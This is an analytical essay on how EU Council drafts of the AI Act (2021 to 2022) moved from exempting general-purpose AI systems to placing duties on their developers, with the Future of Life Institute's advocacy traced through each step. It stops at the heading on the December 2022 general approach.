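# The Future of Life Institute and general-purpose AI rules in the EU Council, 2021 to 2022

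## The gap in the Commission's proposal and the Slovenian text of November 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, then had to agree on its final wording. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by the use their makers intended. It had no rules for general-purpose AI systems (GPAI systems), which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The best-known example at the time was GPT-3, a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020.

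Between November 2021 and December 2022 the Council moved from exempting general-purpose AI systems to placing duties on the companies that develop them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in the United States, had pressed for such duties. After the French government proposed them in May 2022, Jones (2022) reported the news in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* as "France backs major FLI position" and wrote that FLI had wanted the change since the first draft. That claim needs checking against the texts, because a government can reach the same position as an advocacy group for its own reasons.

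### How the Council makes its position

The member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each. Portugal held the presidency when the Commission published its proposal, Slovenia took over in July 2021, and France and the Czech Republic followed in 2022. Officials from every government discuss a proposed law in a working party, in this case the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (WP TELECOM). The presiding state hears their objections and redrafts the proposal as a Presidency compromise text, which it hopes most of them can accept. This text has no legal force, and the next presidency can rewrite it. Once the governments accept a version, their ministers adopt it as the Council's general approach, its position for negotiations with the Parliament. The Council adopted its general approach on the AI Act in December 2022, after three presidencies had each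 written their own provisions on GPAI systems.

### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law. It banned a few practices outright, required little or nothing of most AI systems, and placed most of its requirements on high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk because it was part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use was listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as hiring and education. High-risk systems had to meet the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2 of the proposal (the Chapter 2 requirements), which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

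Whether a system fell under Annex III depended on its "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use the provider intends for it, according to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) trace this approach to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which measured risk by sector and intended use. They argue that the White Paper dealt with only one of the types of automated system spreading at the time, so the proposal did not fit the newest AI when the Commission published it.

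A company that develops a language model can describe it as a tool for working with text, without naming a more specific use. Annex III does not list working with text, so the model is not high-risk and the Chapter 2 requirements do not apply. In *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the Mozilla Foundation called this an effective exemption for developers from several of the law's requirements, although the Commission's proposal contained no explicit exemption.

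Suppose a European start-up buys access to a US developer's large language model, instructs it to score applicants' CVs against a job description, and sells the resulting screening tool to employers under its own name. The developer sells the same model to many other customers for many other purposes and does not mention hiring in its documentation.

Under the Commission's proposal, the start-up is the provider of a high-risk system. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), document 14278/21, reprints the Commission's wording of the provider's duties alongside the Slovenian Presidency's changes. The start-up must meet the Chapter 2 requirements and carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets them. It can do this itself, because outside regulated products the Commission wanted an independent "notified body"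 only for remote biometric identification. It must also enter the tool in an EU database before selling it, keep the technical documentation for ten years and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The employer is the "user", the proposal's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It has lighter duties, which are to follow the start-up's instructions, monitor the tool and keep records.

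The US developer has none of these obligations, even though the proposal covered foreign providers that sell in the Union. The closest provision to a duty was recital 60, under which suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users. A recital explains the articles of a law but does not create an obligation by itself.

The start-up therefore has to answer for training data that it has never seen. Researchers had already found an anti-Muslim bias in one GPAI system. The Future of Life Institute (2022) cited this finding when it argued that European companies building on mainly American systems would be unable to understand the full risks. If the developer's model has such a bias, the CV-screening tool may well mark down applicants with Muslim names. The developer can inspect the training data and retrain the model, but the start-up can only test for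 the bias and try to correct the scores.

### FLI's position paper of August 2021

FLI works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. Its small EU policy team included Mark Brakel, who filed its response to the Commission's consultation, and Risto Uuk, who by late August 2021 was posting on the website FLI maintains about the Act (Uuk, 2021, in *The AI Act*). Uuk was still working on the Act in 2026, when he commented on its enforcement rules as FLI's Head of European Policy and Research (Uuk, 2026).

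The Future of Life Institute responded to the consultation with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, which made ten recommendations. *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) highlighted three of them. The one that bears directly on GPAI systems is that the law should require a complete risk assessment of an AI system instead of classifying the whole system by a single use. The newsletter gave the example of an AI that assesses students. The proposal would regulate the AI in that role, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

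FLI based this recommendation on the paper's prediction that future systems "will be even more generalised than GPT-3" (p. 4, quoted in the reading note *Brakel2021FLIPosition*). It concluded from this that the assessment should cover all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses. In the example, the US developer would have to consider what customers are likely to do with its model, and it could easily foresee that they might use it to screen job applicants. The risk assessment would then start with the company that trained the model.

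One objection in the note is that the foreseeable misuses of such a system may be endless, so no law could address them all. The objection has some force, but the word "foreseeable" sets a limit, and EU law already used it. FLI pointed out in 2022 that product-safety rules commonly refer to "reasonably foreseeable use". The Commission's proposal also required providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that already counted as high-risk. FLI wanted such misuse considered before anyone decided which systems were high-risk. A harder problem is that the recommendation does not settle how the developer and the start-up should divide the work once both have a duty to assess. FLI did not offer its own draft articles on GPAI systems until 2022.

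Two further requests went beyond GPAI systems. FLI wanted providers to consider harm to society even where the harm to each individual is negligible. The paper's example, according to a second reading note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, is political micro-targeting in elections. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues also asked for an assessment of societal harms in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. According to the same note, FLI also wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national regulators that the Commission planned as an adviser, to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", with help from a group of experts, so that the law could keep up with the technology. That would have been a remarkable power for a committee of regulators, since in the EU the Parliament and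 the Council amend laws.

By October FLI was making a simpler demand. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) reported that Politico had covered FLI's recommendation to put large language models on the high-risk list. FLI argued that they need screening for bias and for safety and security flaws before they reach the market. This recommendation was in some tension with the August paper, which had criticised the list's logic. Annex III lists uses, and a language model is a kind of technology, so FLI was now asking for a new type of entry. Either approach would have given the US developer its own duties.

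No available source shows FLI in contact with a national government about the AI Act during these months. Its newsletters report the submission to the Commission, some press coverage and the new website. The *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) does not mention the Act, and the appeal to German politicians that FLI organised that month concerned autonomous weapons. The *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) describes a formal connection between FLI and the French and Finnish governments, but this came from a United Nations plan for digital cooperation. A public newsletter would not necessarily list private meetings, so the lack of any record is only weak evidence that none took place.

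### What the member states asked for in October

WP TELECOM met eight times on the proposal between July and mid-November 2021. In October the Slovenian Presidency asked the governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and by its own count 18 of them replied. The Council's secretariat collected the comments in two tables. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), numbered WK 14060/2021, contains comments from 17 states. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) contains those of Hungary and Ireland and some additional ones from France.

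In its general remarks, Belgium warned that people can repurpose AI systems for various uses, each with its own peculiarities. It wanted a balance between one consistent set of rules and specialised rules for some sectors, such as law enforcement. It also asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier should be responsible for removing or reducing a risk. It feared that if contracts could settle the matter, all the responsibility might end up with the user. The start-up in the example faces the same danger, since a large developer can write its terms of sale so that the customer bears the risk.

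The Netherlands wanted clearer roles for organisations that are both provider and user, and worried that a broad definition of AI would overburden small firms. Denmark put agreement on scope and definitions first. The Czech government, which would chair the Council a year later, doubted that the EU needed a single law for all sectors. The French government's opening suggestions dealt with national security and policing.

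None of these remarks is a request to exempt GPAI systems or to regulate their developers. The Council deleted passages from the larger table before releasing it, so the public version does not fully show who asked for what, and the origin of the exemption remains unclear. The Presidency gave a reason for the exemption in its progress report of 22 November, which, like the compromise text, is titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). It pointed to cases where a company builds general-purpose technology into another system and the original provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law.

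### Recital 70a and Article 52a

The Presidency's compromise text followed on 29 November. The partial draft covered Articles 1 to 7, the first three annexes and a few related provisions, and it contained the Council's first rules on GPAI systems. Those rules exempted the systems and treated anyone who gave one a regulated purpose, such as hiring, as its provider.

The text defines GPAI systems only in recital 70a, as systems that can perform "generally applicable functions" such as recognising images or speech, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. This definition is so broad that a program that only transcribes speech could qualify, along with GPT-3. Later presidencies reused the wording. The Presidency also wrote in the recital that GPAI systems have no intended purpose, and put the same sentence in the definition of "intended purpose" in Article 3(12), where it would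 have legal force.

Article 52a, the sole article in a new Title IVA, has four paragraphs:

- Under paragraph 1, placing a GPAI system on the market, putting it into service or using it does not by itself bring the system under the regulation. This exemption reaches past the Chapter 2 requirements to every other provision.
- Paragraph 2 makes a new provider. Anyone who takes a GPAI system that is already available and markets it under their own name, puts it into service or uses it for a purpose that the regulation covers becomes the provider of the regulated system.
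- Paragraph 3 extends this to anyone who integrates a GPAI system into another AI system with such a purpose, whether or not they modify it.
- Paragraph 4 applies all of this to open-source systems as well.

The start-up falls under paragraph 3 and remains the provider, with the same duties as under the Commission's proposal. The Slovenian text made the developer's exemption explicit, where previously it had followed from the Commission's definitions. Under the Commission's wording, sales material counted as evidence of intended purpose, so a developer that advertised its model for sorting job applications might have made it high-risk. The new sentence in Article 3(12) made that much harder to argue, although the words "any person" in paragraph 2 might still have covered a developer that sold its own model expressly for hiring.

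Under paragraph 2, an employer that used the language model directly to rank CVs, without the start-up's product, would also become a provider with the full set of duties, merely by using it that way. Under the Commission's wording this was at least doubtful, since such an employer had arguably developed nothing.

Recital 70a ends by applying the earlier idea of cooperation to GPAI providers by name. They should help other providers and users to comply, "as appropriate", although the same recital introduces them as people who contribute to AI systems "without being providers". Article 52a has no matching duty, so the developer could decline to tell the start-up how the training data was chosen.

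The Presidency's reasoning justifies leaving the duties that depend on the use with the start-up, because the US developer does not know which of its customers screen CVs and cannot arrange human oversight in an employer's personnel department. But it does not explain why the developer should have no duties over data and testing, which only the developer controls. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, made the related objection that the exemption would move the burden to small firms and start-ups and could stifle innovation. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) took up this objection. Several governments had already raised the cost to small firms, but as a complaint about the proposal in general.

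FLI got the opposite of what it had asked for on GPAI systems. The Presidency added digital infrastructure, the control of emissions and insurance to the high-risk list, but not language models. Its change to the AI Board's role slightly resembled FLI's request. A new point in Article 58 let the Board give an advisory opinion on changes to the high-risk list and the list of AI techniques, but gave it no power to amend the Act. The Dutch comments are a likelier source for this point than FLI's paper, because the Netherlands had asked for member states to have more say over the same two lists, and national regulators sit on the Board.

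The Slovenian Presidency left the matter open in its progress report, which listed the division of responsibilities among the issues for further work. Several member states had noted that providers would carry most of the obligations even though many companies may be involved in one AI system. France took over the presidency and the unfinished draft on 1 January 2022.

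## FLI's draft articles and the French text of May 2022

In March 2022, the third month of France's Council presidency, FLI published draft articles on GPAI systems, which its 2021 paper had lacked. They open the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which has nine further chapters on subjects such as manipulation, whistleblowers and the AI Board. In May, FLI repeated the articles unchanged in its brief *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, with Uuk as the contact. FLI wrote in the brief that the French Presidency was still reviewing the governments' comments on Article 52a, the Slovenian exemption, so the brief probably predates the text France circulated on 13 May.

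### What FLI drafted

FLI's Article 3 defines a GPAI system by what it can do. It reuses the list of functions in the Slovenian recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes. The Slovenian Presidency had concluded that systems with such functions have no intended purpose. FLI instead wrote that they can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes", which brought them back within the scope of a law based on the purposes of AI systems.

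FLI explained the definition with image recognition. A system that finds signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose, a system that finds potholes has another, and a system that can do both has two. A GPAI system can have many more. FLI did not say how many tasks are enough. The question was still open in 2023, when Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin compared four ways of telling systems with a fixed purpose from systems without one in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*.

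Article 4a gives the developer six duties:

- comply in full with Article 15, the Chapter 2 requirement on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- comply with the rest of Chapter 2 "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system;
- give safety information and instructions to users and others in the supply chain;
- check regularly for new risks, including any that come to light in novel uses;
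- register the system in the EU database.

FLI did not explain why it singled out Article 15. A likely reason is that a developer can test a model for security holes without knowing who its customers are, whereas human oversight depends on the workplace where someone uses the system. The phrase "to the fullest extent possible" is the article's weak point, because a developer could argue that very little is possible.

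Article 4b would require a notified body, an outside assessor, to examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation before the product reached the market. The Commission's proposal let the maker of a CV-screening tool assess itself, so FLI was asking for a stricter check on the general model than on a hiring product built from it. In *AIA in-depth*, a summary of its papers on the Act, ALLAI also called for outside assessment, but for all high-risk systems.

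Article 4c deals with companies that adapt a GPAI system. FLI said it wanted the original developer and the companies building on its work to be providers at the same time. The wording does not quite achieve this. Its first sentence makes the adapting company "one of the providers", but the second makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". Article 28 of the Commission's proposal covered companies that put their own name on a high-risk system, changed its purpose or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, it released the original provider from its duties. FLI did not propose to change that rule, so a developer could have argued from FLI's text that its duties ended once a customer adapted the model.

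### The case for duties on developers

FLI's broadest argument was that a flaw in a widely used model spreads to the applications built on it. In May it wrote that one failure could affect hundreds of them, citing OpenAI's account of the products that ran on GPT-3. An anti-Muslim bias in the model could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small firms might discover it only while experimenting.

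That is a good reason to examine a model before hundreds of companies build on it, but a weaker one for a definition as wide as FLI's, under which a model with two customers would go to the same outside assessor as GPT-3. FLI also made no exception for open-source models. Mozilla (2022) later warned that putting the full burden of compliance on those who publish such models would encourage them to hide their work from public scrutiny, which would harm safety research.

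FLI supported the argument with incidents that vary in strength as evidence. Researchers had found the anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 itself. For the leaking of personal data, however, FLI cited a study in which researchers had extracted the data from GPT-2, the previous model. FLI also wrote that a chatbot built on GPT-3 "told a person to commit suicide", but its source was a test by the health-technology company Nabla, which had invented the patient. The bias and the leak are still strong evidence for duties on developers, because both come from training, which a customer cannot redo. The chatbot test shows the danger of using a general model in medicine at least as much as it shows a need for such duties.

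ALLAI objected on economic grounds that the exemption moves the burden of compliance to small firms. These firms might find compliance too expensive, or technically impossible because they cannot access the model's internals. European start-ups could then lose access to the best systems, which would benefit competitors in the United States and China. ALLAI added that even if a developer helped its customers, they would depend on it, bear full responsibility for any damage and have no proper means of redress.

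FLI's articles address only part of this. They would give the start-up better information and a model that someone had already checked. But the start-up would remain a provider under Article 4c, and FLI did not say whether it could rely on the developer's certificate instead of testing the same things again. The articles also do not create a right to redress. In *General Purpose AI* (2023), Catelijne Muller of ALLAI points to an indirect benefit. She writes that under the liability rules the Commission had proposed by then, a breach of the AI Act would help a claimant show that the provider had caused the damage, so a developer outside the Act would escape those rules as well.

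FLI's remaining claim was that developers are "best placed to estimate foreseeable uses and misuses". Its own examples cast some doubt on this. GPT-3 had surprised its makers by learning to write simple programs, and beyond a certain size it could also do calculations. The claim is more convincing as a comparison between developers and their customers, because the developer knows the training data and can see what many customers do with the model, while each customer sees only its own product.

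### Can a developer assess a risk without knowing the use?

One argument for the exemption was that a developer cannot classify a system whose use it does not know. FLI answered with the product-safety standard of reasonably foreseeable use. Under this standard, a developer should try to foresee misuse and deal with the risks beforehand, but is not expected to foresee them all. The duty to check regularly for new risks was meant to catch the rest. This answer is convincing for the CV-screening tool. Although the US developer cannot know how the start-up will word its instructions or what an employer will do with a score, it can give its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change.

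Muller examined the question in more detail by going through the Chapter 2 requirements one at a time. She found only a few elements that a developer would struggle to meet without knowing what the model would be used for, including the oversight measures that the user must carry out and the rule that two people must verify certain results. For data governance, a developer could meet the general quality standards and tell customers where the data has gaps. She also argued that only the developer can meet some requirements. For example, a company further down the chain may be unable to add a logging function if the developer did not build one into the model.

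Muller called this assessment preliminary, and ALLAI was arguing for developer duties. She also did not address whether anyone could technically meet the requirements, which is a serious question for the training data of a large language model. Still, her review greatly weakens the case for a complete exemption. Not knowing how a system will be used is a reason to excuse its developer from particular requirements, which is what the French Presidency chose to do.

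### The French articles

The French text is the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), document 9029/22. It replaces Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The Presidency said it wanted to better balance the duties of developers of GPAI systems and providers of high-risk systems that use them. Officials discussed the text in WP TELECOM on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

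The definition, in Article 3(1b), keeps the list of functions but covers systems that the provider intends to perform them, whereas FLI's draft covered systems "able to" perform them. The definition also includes open-source software. Muller objected to the same wording when it reappeared in the Council's general approach, because almost every current AI system detects patterns and the words "and others" leave the list open, and both objections also apply to FLI's list.

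Article 4b applies to GPAI systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Their developers must meet five of the Chapter 2 requirements, one of them only in part:

- Article 9, on risk management;
- Article 10, on the quality and governance of data;
- Article 11, on technical documentation;
- most of Article 13, on the instructions that go to users;
- Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

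The sixth paragraph of Article 4b makes these requirements workable by requiring the developer to read any reference to a system's intended purpose as its *possible* use in a high-risk system. A company could no longer avoid the rules by saying that its model was only for working with text. Muller saw this as a version of the foreseeable use that ALLAI had asked for. Possible use is arguably wider, since it has no reasonableness limit.

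The Presidency left out Article 12, on record-keeping, and Article 14, on human oversight. In Williams's *New Statesman* article, *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, criticised the second omission. She thought human oversight would be an extremely tough duty for developers, but that their customers could do little about it alone. Jones reported that FLI had just held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Edwards, so she was not a wholly detached observer.

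Developers would also have to register the system, affix the CE mark, monitor it after sale, correct faults and keep the documentation for ten years. They would check their own compliance by internal control. The French text shortens that procedure by dropping the step in which a provider verifies its quality management system, one of the two things FLI wanted a notified body to examine.

Paragraph 5 contains the binding duty to help other companies that was missing from the Slovenian text. Developers must cooperate with providers who want to use the system for a high-risk purpose and give them the necessary information. This cooperation must preserve intellectual property and trade secrets "as appropriate". Edwards feared that the exception "could pretty much render this duty non-existent". The risk is clear for training data, because a developer can easily call its composition a trade secret.

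Article 4c exempts a developer from all of Article 4b if its instructions explicitly exclude high-risk uses. The exclusion must be in good faith, and it is invalid if the developer has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the developer detects or learns of statistically significant trends of misuse, it must take all necessary measures to stop them. Article 55a(3) also exempts micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from all of Article 4b, without these conditions.

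FLI had written that almost all the creators of these systems were large American or Chinese multinationals. If so, the exemption for smaller firms would cover few of them. But FLI's own list of influential systems included GPT-NeoX-20B, from the small research collective EleutherAI, and a flaw in a small developer's model spreads as far as one in a large developer's.

| | FLI's draft articles | French text |
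|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All GPAI systems | GPAI systems with a possible high-risk use |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In full | In full |
| Risk management, data governance and documentation | "To the fullest extent possible" | In full |
| Record-keeping and human oversight | "To the fullest extent possible" | Not required |
| Information for other companies | Instructions and safety information | Instructions, cooperation and necessary information, with protection for trade secrets |
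| After the system is on sale | Regular checks for new risks | Monitoring and correction of faults |
| Registration | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | A notified body | The developer |
| Exceptions | None | Developers that exclude high-risk uses; small and medium-sized firms |

The French Presidency accepted FLI's main point, that the developer should have duties of its own before a model reaches the market. On risk management, data and documentation, its text was stricter than FLI's because it did not limit the duties to what is possible. FLI got much less of what it wanted on enforcement and exceptions. Jones's newsletter praised the requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management but mentioned neither the opt-out nor the exemption for smaller firms. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, told Williams that the text was a welcome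 improvement but still insufficient. He objected to the partial set of requirements, the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms. Industry groups thought the text went too far.

### The CV-screening tool under the French text

Suppose first that the US developer is a large company and does not exclude any uses. Customers may use its model for hiring, so Article 4b applies. The developer has to treat applicant screening as a possible use in its risk management, examine its training data for bias, document the results and state the model's limits in its instructions. It then checks this work itself. The start-up remains the provider of the hiring tool and still has to meet all the Chapter 2 requirements, including human oversight and record-keeping. But it can now ask the developer whether the model treats Muslim names differently, and the developer is legally required to give it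 the information it needs, unless doing so would reveal a trade secret.

Suppose the developer now adds a sentence to its documentation forbidding every high-risk use. If the exclusion is valid, Article 4b no longer applies, including its requirements to examine the data and to cooperate. The start-up can ignore the ban and build its tool without help, or look for another model. Either way, it is in the position ALLAI had warned about.

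Much depends on when an exclusion is valid. If the start-up told the developer about its product when it signed up, the developer had reason to expect a forbidden use and the exclusion should fail. The case is harder if the developer has heard nothing from its customers, because anyone who sells a model as flexible as GPT-3 has some reason to think that a customer may misuse it. The Presidency did not say whether it intended a strict reading, under which the exclusion would hardly ever work for the systems that concerned FLI most, or a lenient one, under which one sentence in the documentation would be enough.

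The duty to act on misuse does not fill the gap, because it applies only to statistically significant trends, and misuse by a single start-up is not one. A developer that has opted out would also have no duty to look for such trends, since the obligation to monitor a system after sale is part of Article 4b, which no longer applies to that developer. FLI's articles contain no such opt-out. Under them, the US developer would have had to assess foreseeable misuse regardless of what it wrote in its documentation.

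### The Euractiv article of 30 May

Uuk returned to the subject in the news outlet Euractiv with Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) began with a large language model that Meta had recently released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes. Yet under the coming Act, Shrishak and Uuk wrote, users would bear all the responsibility for the safety of such systems.

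That was true of the Slovenian text but not of the French one, which was by then 17 days old. The article's introduction says the "first partial compromise text" has an article on GPAI systems but fails to address the harms. Both FLI's May brief and the French Presidency's cover note use that name for the Slovenian draft of November 2021. The article is therefore not evidence of what FLI thought was missing from the French text.

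Its main demand also differs from FLI's draft. In the passage that Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) quotes, Shrishak and Uuk want developers to count as providers and companies that use the systems for specific applications to count as "users". They add that a recent report from the Parliament's two lead committees did not make this clear. Under that rule, the start-up would have only the light duties of a user, although it designed the hiring tool and sells it under its own name. Under FLI's Article 4c, it would have been one of the providers. The draft article is the better rule for this case because it leaves someone responsible for the finished tool, which the US developer may never see.

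## The Czech texts, the opposition and the general approach of December 2022

The Czech Republic took over the presidency on 1 July 2022 and aimed for a general approach by December. In June its officials had asked the other governments for their views on four open issues. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists them as the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. GPAI systems were not among them. The officials had worked from the French progress report and the governments' own comments, so the omission suggests that few governments had made the French articles on GPAI a priority. It does not prove that every government had accepted those articles, because the officials called the four only "some of the main outstanding issues".

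The Czech Presidency kept the main French rules in its second compromise text, which WP TELECOM discussed on 20 July. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) shows this draft alongside Italy's comments. Developers still had to meet the same five Chapter 2 requirements if customers might use their GPAI system for a high-risk purpose, but could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses.

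### What the governments wrote

The governments had until 2 September to comment on the July text. Italy commented on the articles immediately before and after the GPAI rules but left the rows for Articles 4a to 4c empty. On 4 October, the Council of the EU circulated comments from Finland and Ireland, which deal only with a part of the next draft that did not contain these articles. None of this is evidence that the three governments supported or opposed duties on developers.

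In comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 19 September, the German government asked whether requiring "error-free" training data for high-risk systems matched the state of research. The July text required data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The question matters especially for language models, because a start-up might check a few thousand CVs by hand, but nobody could do that with all the text used to train a model like GPT-3. Applying the data requirement to GPAI developers unchanged, as the July text did, would have been difficult in practice.

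### The September draft

The Presidency rewrote the GPAI articles in the second part of its third compromise text, which the Council of the EU issued on 23 September as document 12549/22. The July text set out developers' duties in the Act itself. Under the new text, the Commission would set them out later in an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under a power the law gives it. It would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to "specify and adapt" the Chapter 2 requirements for GPAI systems.

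The Presidency explained that it wanted to tailor the requirements to the characteristics of general-purpose AI systems. The Commission would have to consider technical feasibility and developments in technology and the market. The Presidency had already used implementing acts for other questions in the July text, which allowed the Commission to specify which techniques count as AI and required it to explain when a system's output is "purely accessory" to a human decision and the system therefore not high-risk. Finland called an implementing act "a wrong instrument" for the second question and preferred guidelines. It did not say whether it also objected to using one for the GPAI rules.

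The Presidency broadened the requirements on paper by replacing the French list of five with a reference to the whole of Chapter 2, which brought back record-keeping and human oversight. How much of the chapter would apply to developers depended on how the Commission interpreted the word "adapt". The Presidency also kept a sentence from the earlier text saying that references to Chapter 2 meant only the requirements in Article 4b. That had made sense when Article 4b contained a shorter list, but it was circular now that Article 4b itself referred to Chapter 2.

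The Presidency made several smaller changes, most of which closed gaps in the French text:

- To opt out, a developer had to exclude "all" high-risk uses. The July text said "any", which a developer might have read as allowing it to exclude just one.
- A developer had to act on any misuse it detected or heard about. Previously this duty covered only "statistically significant trends".
- Small and medium-sized firms kept their exemption only if they had no partner or linked enterprises. The Presidency wanted to stop large companies from using small ones to avoid the rules.
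- The Commission could adopt further implementing acts on the information that developers must give to other providers.

The timing created a new problem. The Chapter 2 requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted the implementing act, but the developer's duties to assess its system, register it and affix the CE mark would apply even without the act. If the Commission was late, a developer might have had to certify that its system met requirements that did not yet exist.

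### The case against direct duties

Four days later, BSA (2022), the Business Software Alliance, and nine other industry associations published a joint statement urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals on GPAI systems and keep to the Act's risk-based approach. The Commission had regulated AI according to its use, but the associations said the new rules would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI. They also expected the rules to harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. Morrison (2022), in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*, quoted their description of the change as a "fundamental departure from its original objective".

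The associations had a point about the burden. Article 4b(6) required developers to treat every possible high-risk use as if it were the system's intended purpose. Because the Council's definition was wide, a company selling a speech-recognition program might have to consider its use in hiring, policing, border control and every other area in Annex III, even if most of its customers only wanted to transcribe meetings.

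The burden justifies a narrower definition or lighter requirements, but not leaving GPT-3 out of the law, because its flaws spread to the products built on it. The associations also overstated the departure from the risk-based approach. Article 4b covered only systems with a possible high-risk use, though that condition would exclude few models as flexible as GPT-3.

Matteo Quattrocchi of BSA wanted compliance obligations to fall on "the entities best placed" to meet them. FLI had used the same phrase when it argued that developers were best placed to foresee misuse. Both sides could use the principle because different companies are best placed to meet different requirements. The US developer can test how its model treats names, while the start-up and its customers know how the scores affect hiring.

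The September draft came before the joint statement, so the statement cannot have caused the move to an implementing act, though the associations may have made the same points privately beforehand. The Presidency kept GPAI systems within the Act, against the associations' main demand.

The American government made a similar case in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, an informal diplomatic paper from October 2022. American officials objected that developers would have to meet requirements for high-risk systems regardless of how much control they had over how their systems were used. They argued that risk management under the Act is a continuing process and that a developer may know little about where and how a customer uses its system. Applying these duties to every GPAI developer would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The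 officials described the September revision of these articles as still to come, so their objections concern direct duties rather than the implementing act.

The argument about limited knowledge holds for some requirements but not others, as Muller's review of Chapter 2 later showed. The officials did not distinguish between them. The US government also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because many of the developers were American.

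Their objection on trade secrets is harder to follow. They recommended removing Articles 4b(5) and 4c if these would force developers to disclose trade secrets or let others use them. Article 4b(5) already contained the protection for trade secrets that Edwards had criticised as too generous to developers. Article 4c contained the opt-out and did not deal with sharing information, so removing it would have deprived American developers of their easiest way to avoid the duties.

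### The letter of 25 October

FLI and nine other organisations, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, argued for direct duties in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a letter to members of the European Parliament. WP TELECOM discussed the Council's fourth compromise text on the same day, but the letter is not evidence that FLI lobbied the Council over that text. The signatories did not mention the proposed implementing act.

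They wanted developers to meet all the Chapter 2 requirements before a system reached the market, regardless of how they made it available to customers. FLI had asked for less in March, when its draft required full compliance only on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But the letter does not repeat FLI's demand for a check by an outside body.

"Users", which in the letter includes companies that build products on a GPAI system, would do the work specific to each use. They would arrange human oversight, keep logs and documentation for their own application, and test it further for accuracy and robustness. The signatories thought this especially important for new uses that a developer could not reasonably foresee.

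The signatories justified the division by control, resources and capabilities. They repeated FLI's argument that a flaw in one system spreads to many applications. They also wrote that the few developers are rich, while a customer usually cannot change the model, would struggle to examine its data and does not know the reasons behind its design. The division answers the American objection fairly well, because it gives the customer the tasks that depend on knowing how the system will be used. But human oversight and logging are Chapter 2 requirements, so both parties would have to meet them, and the signatories did not say where the developer's part would end. They also called companies like the start-up "users", although under the Council's text a company that sells a hiring tool under its own name is a provider.

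### A narrower definition

The signatories used a definition that FLI researchers, including Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Risto Uuk, had proposed on 5 October. Under this definition, a system is general-purpose if it can handle, or be adapted to handle, "a range" of different tasks, and if its developers did not deliberately train it for every one of them.

The Council's definition covered systems that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech or translating. The researchers' definition depended on what the system could do beyond its training. A program trained only to translate would be a GPAI system under the Council's definition, which lists translation, but not under the researchers'. GPT-3 would qualify under both. Its developers trained it to predict the next word in a text, and people then used it to translate and write code.

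The proposal would have partly met the industry's complaint by excluding single-function tools from the GPAI rules. It also corrected FLI's March draft, which had borrowed the Council's list of functions. But it still did not specify how many tasks make "a range", and it depended on facts about training that mainly the developer knows. A developer could deliberately train a model on thousands of tasks and then argue that its customers used it only for those. To prove otherwise, a regulator would have to find tasks outside the training, although this should not be difficult for a large language model.

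### The general approach

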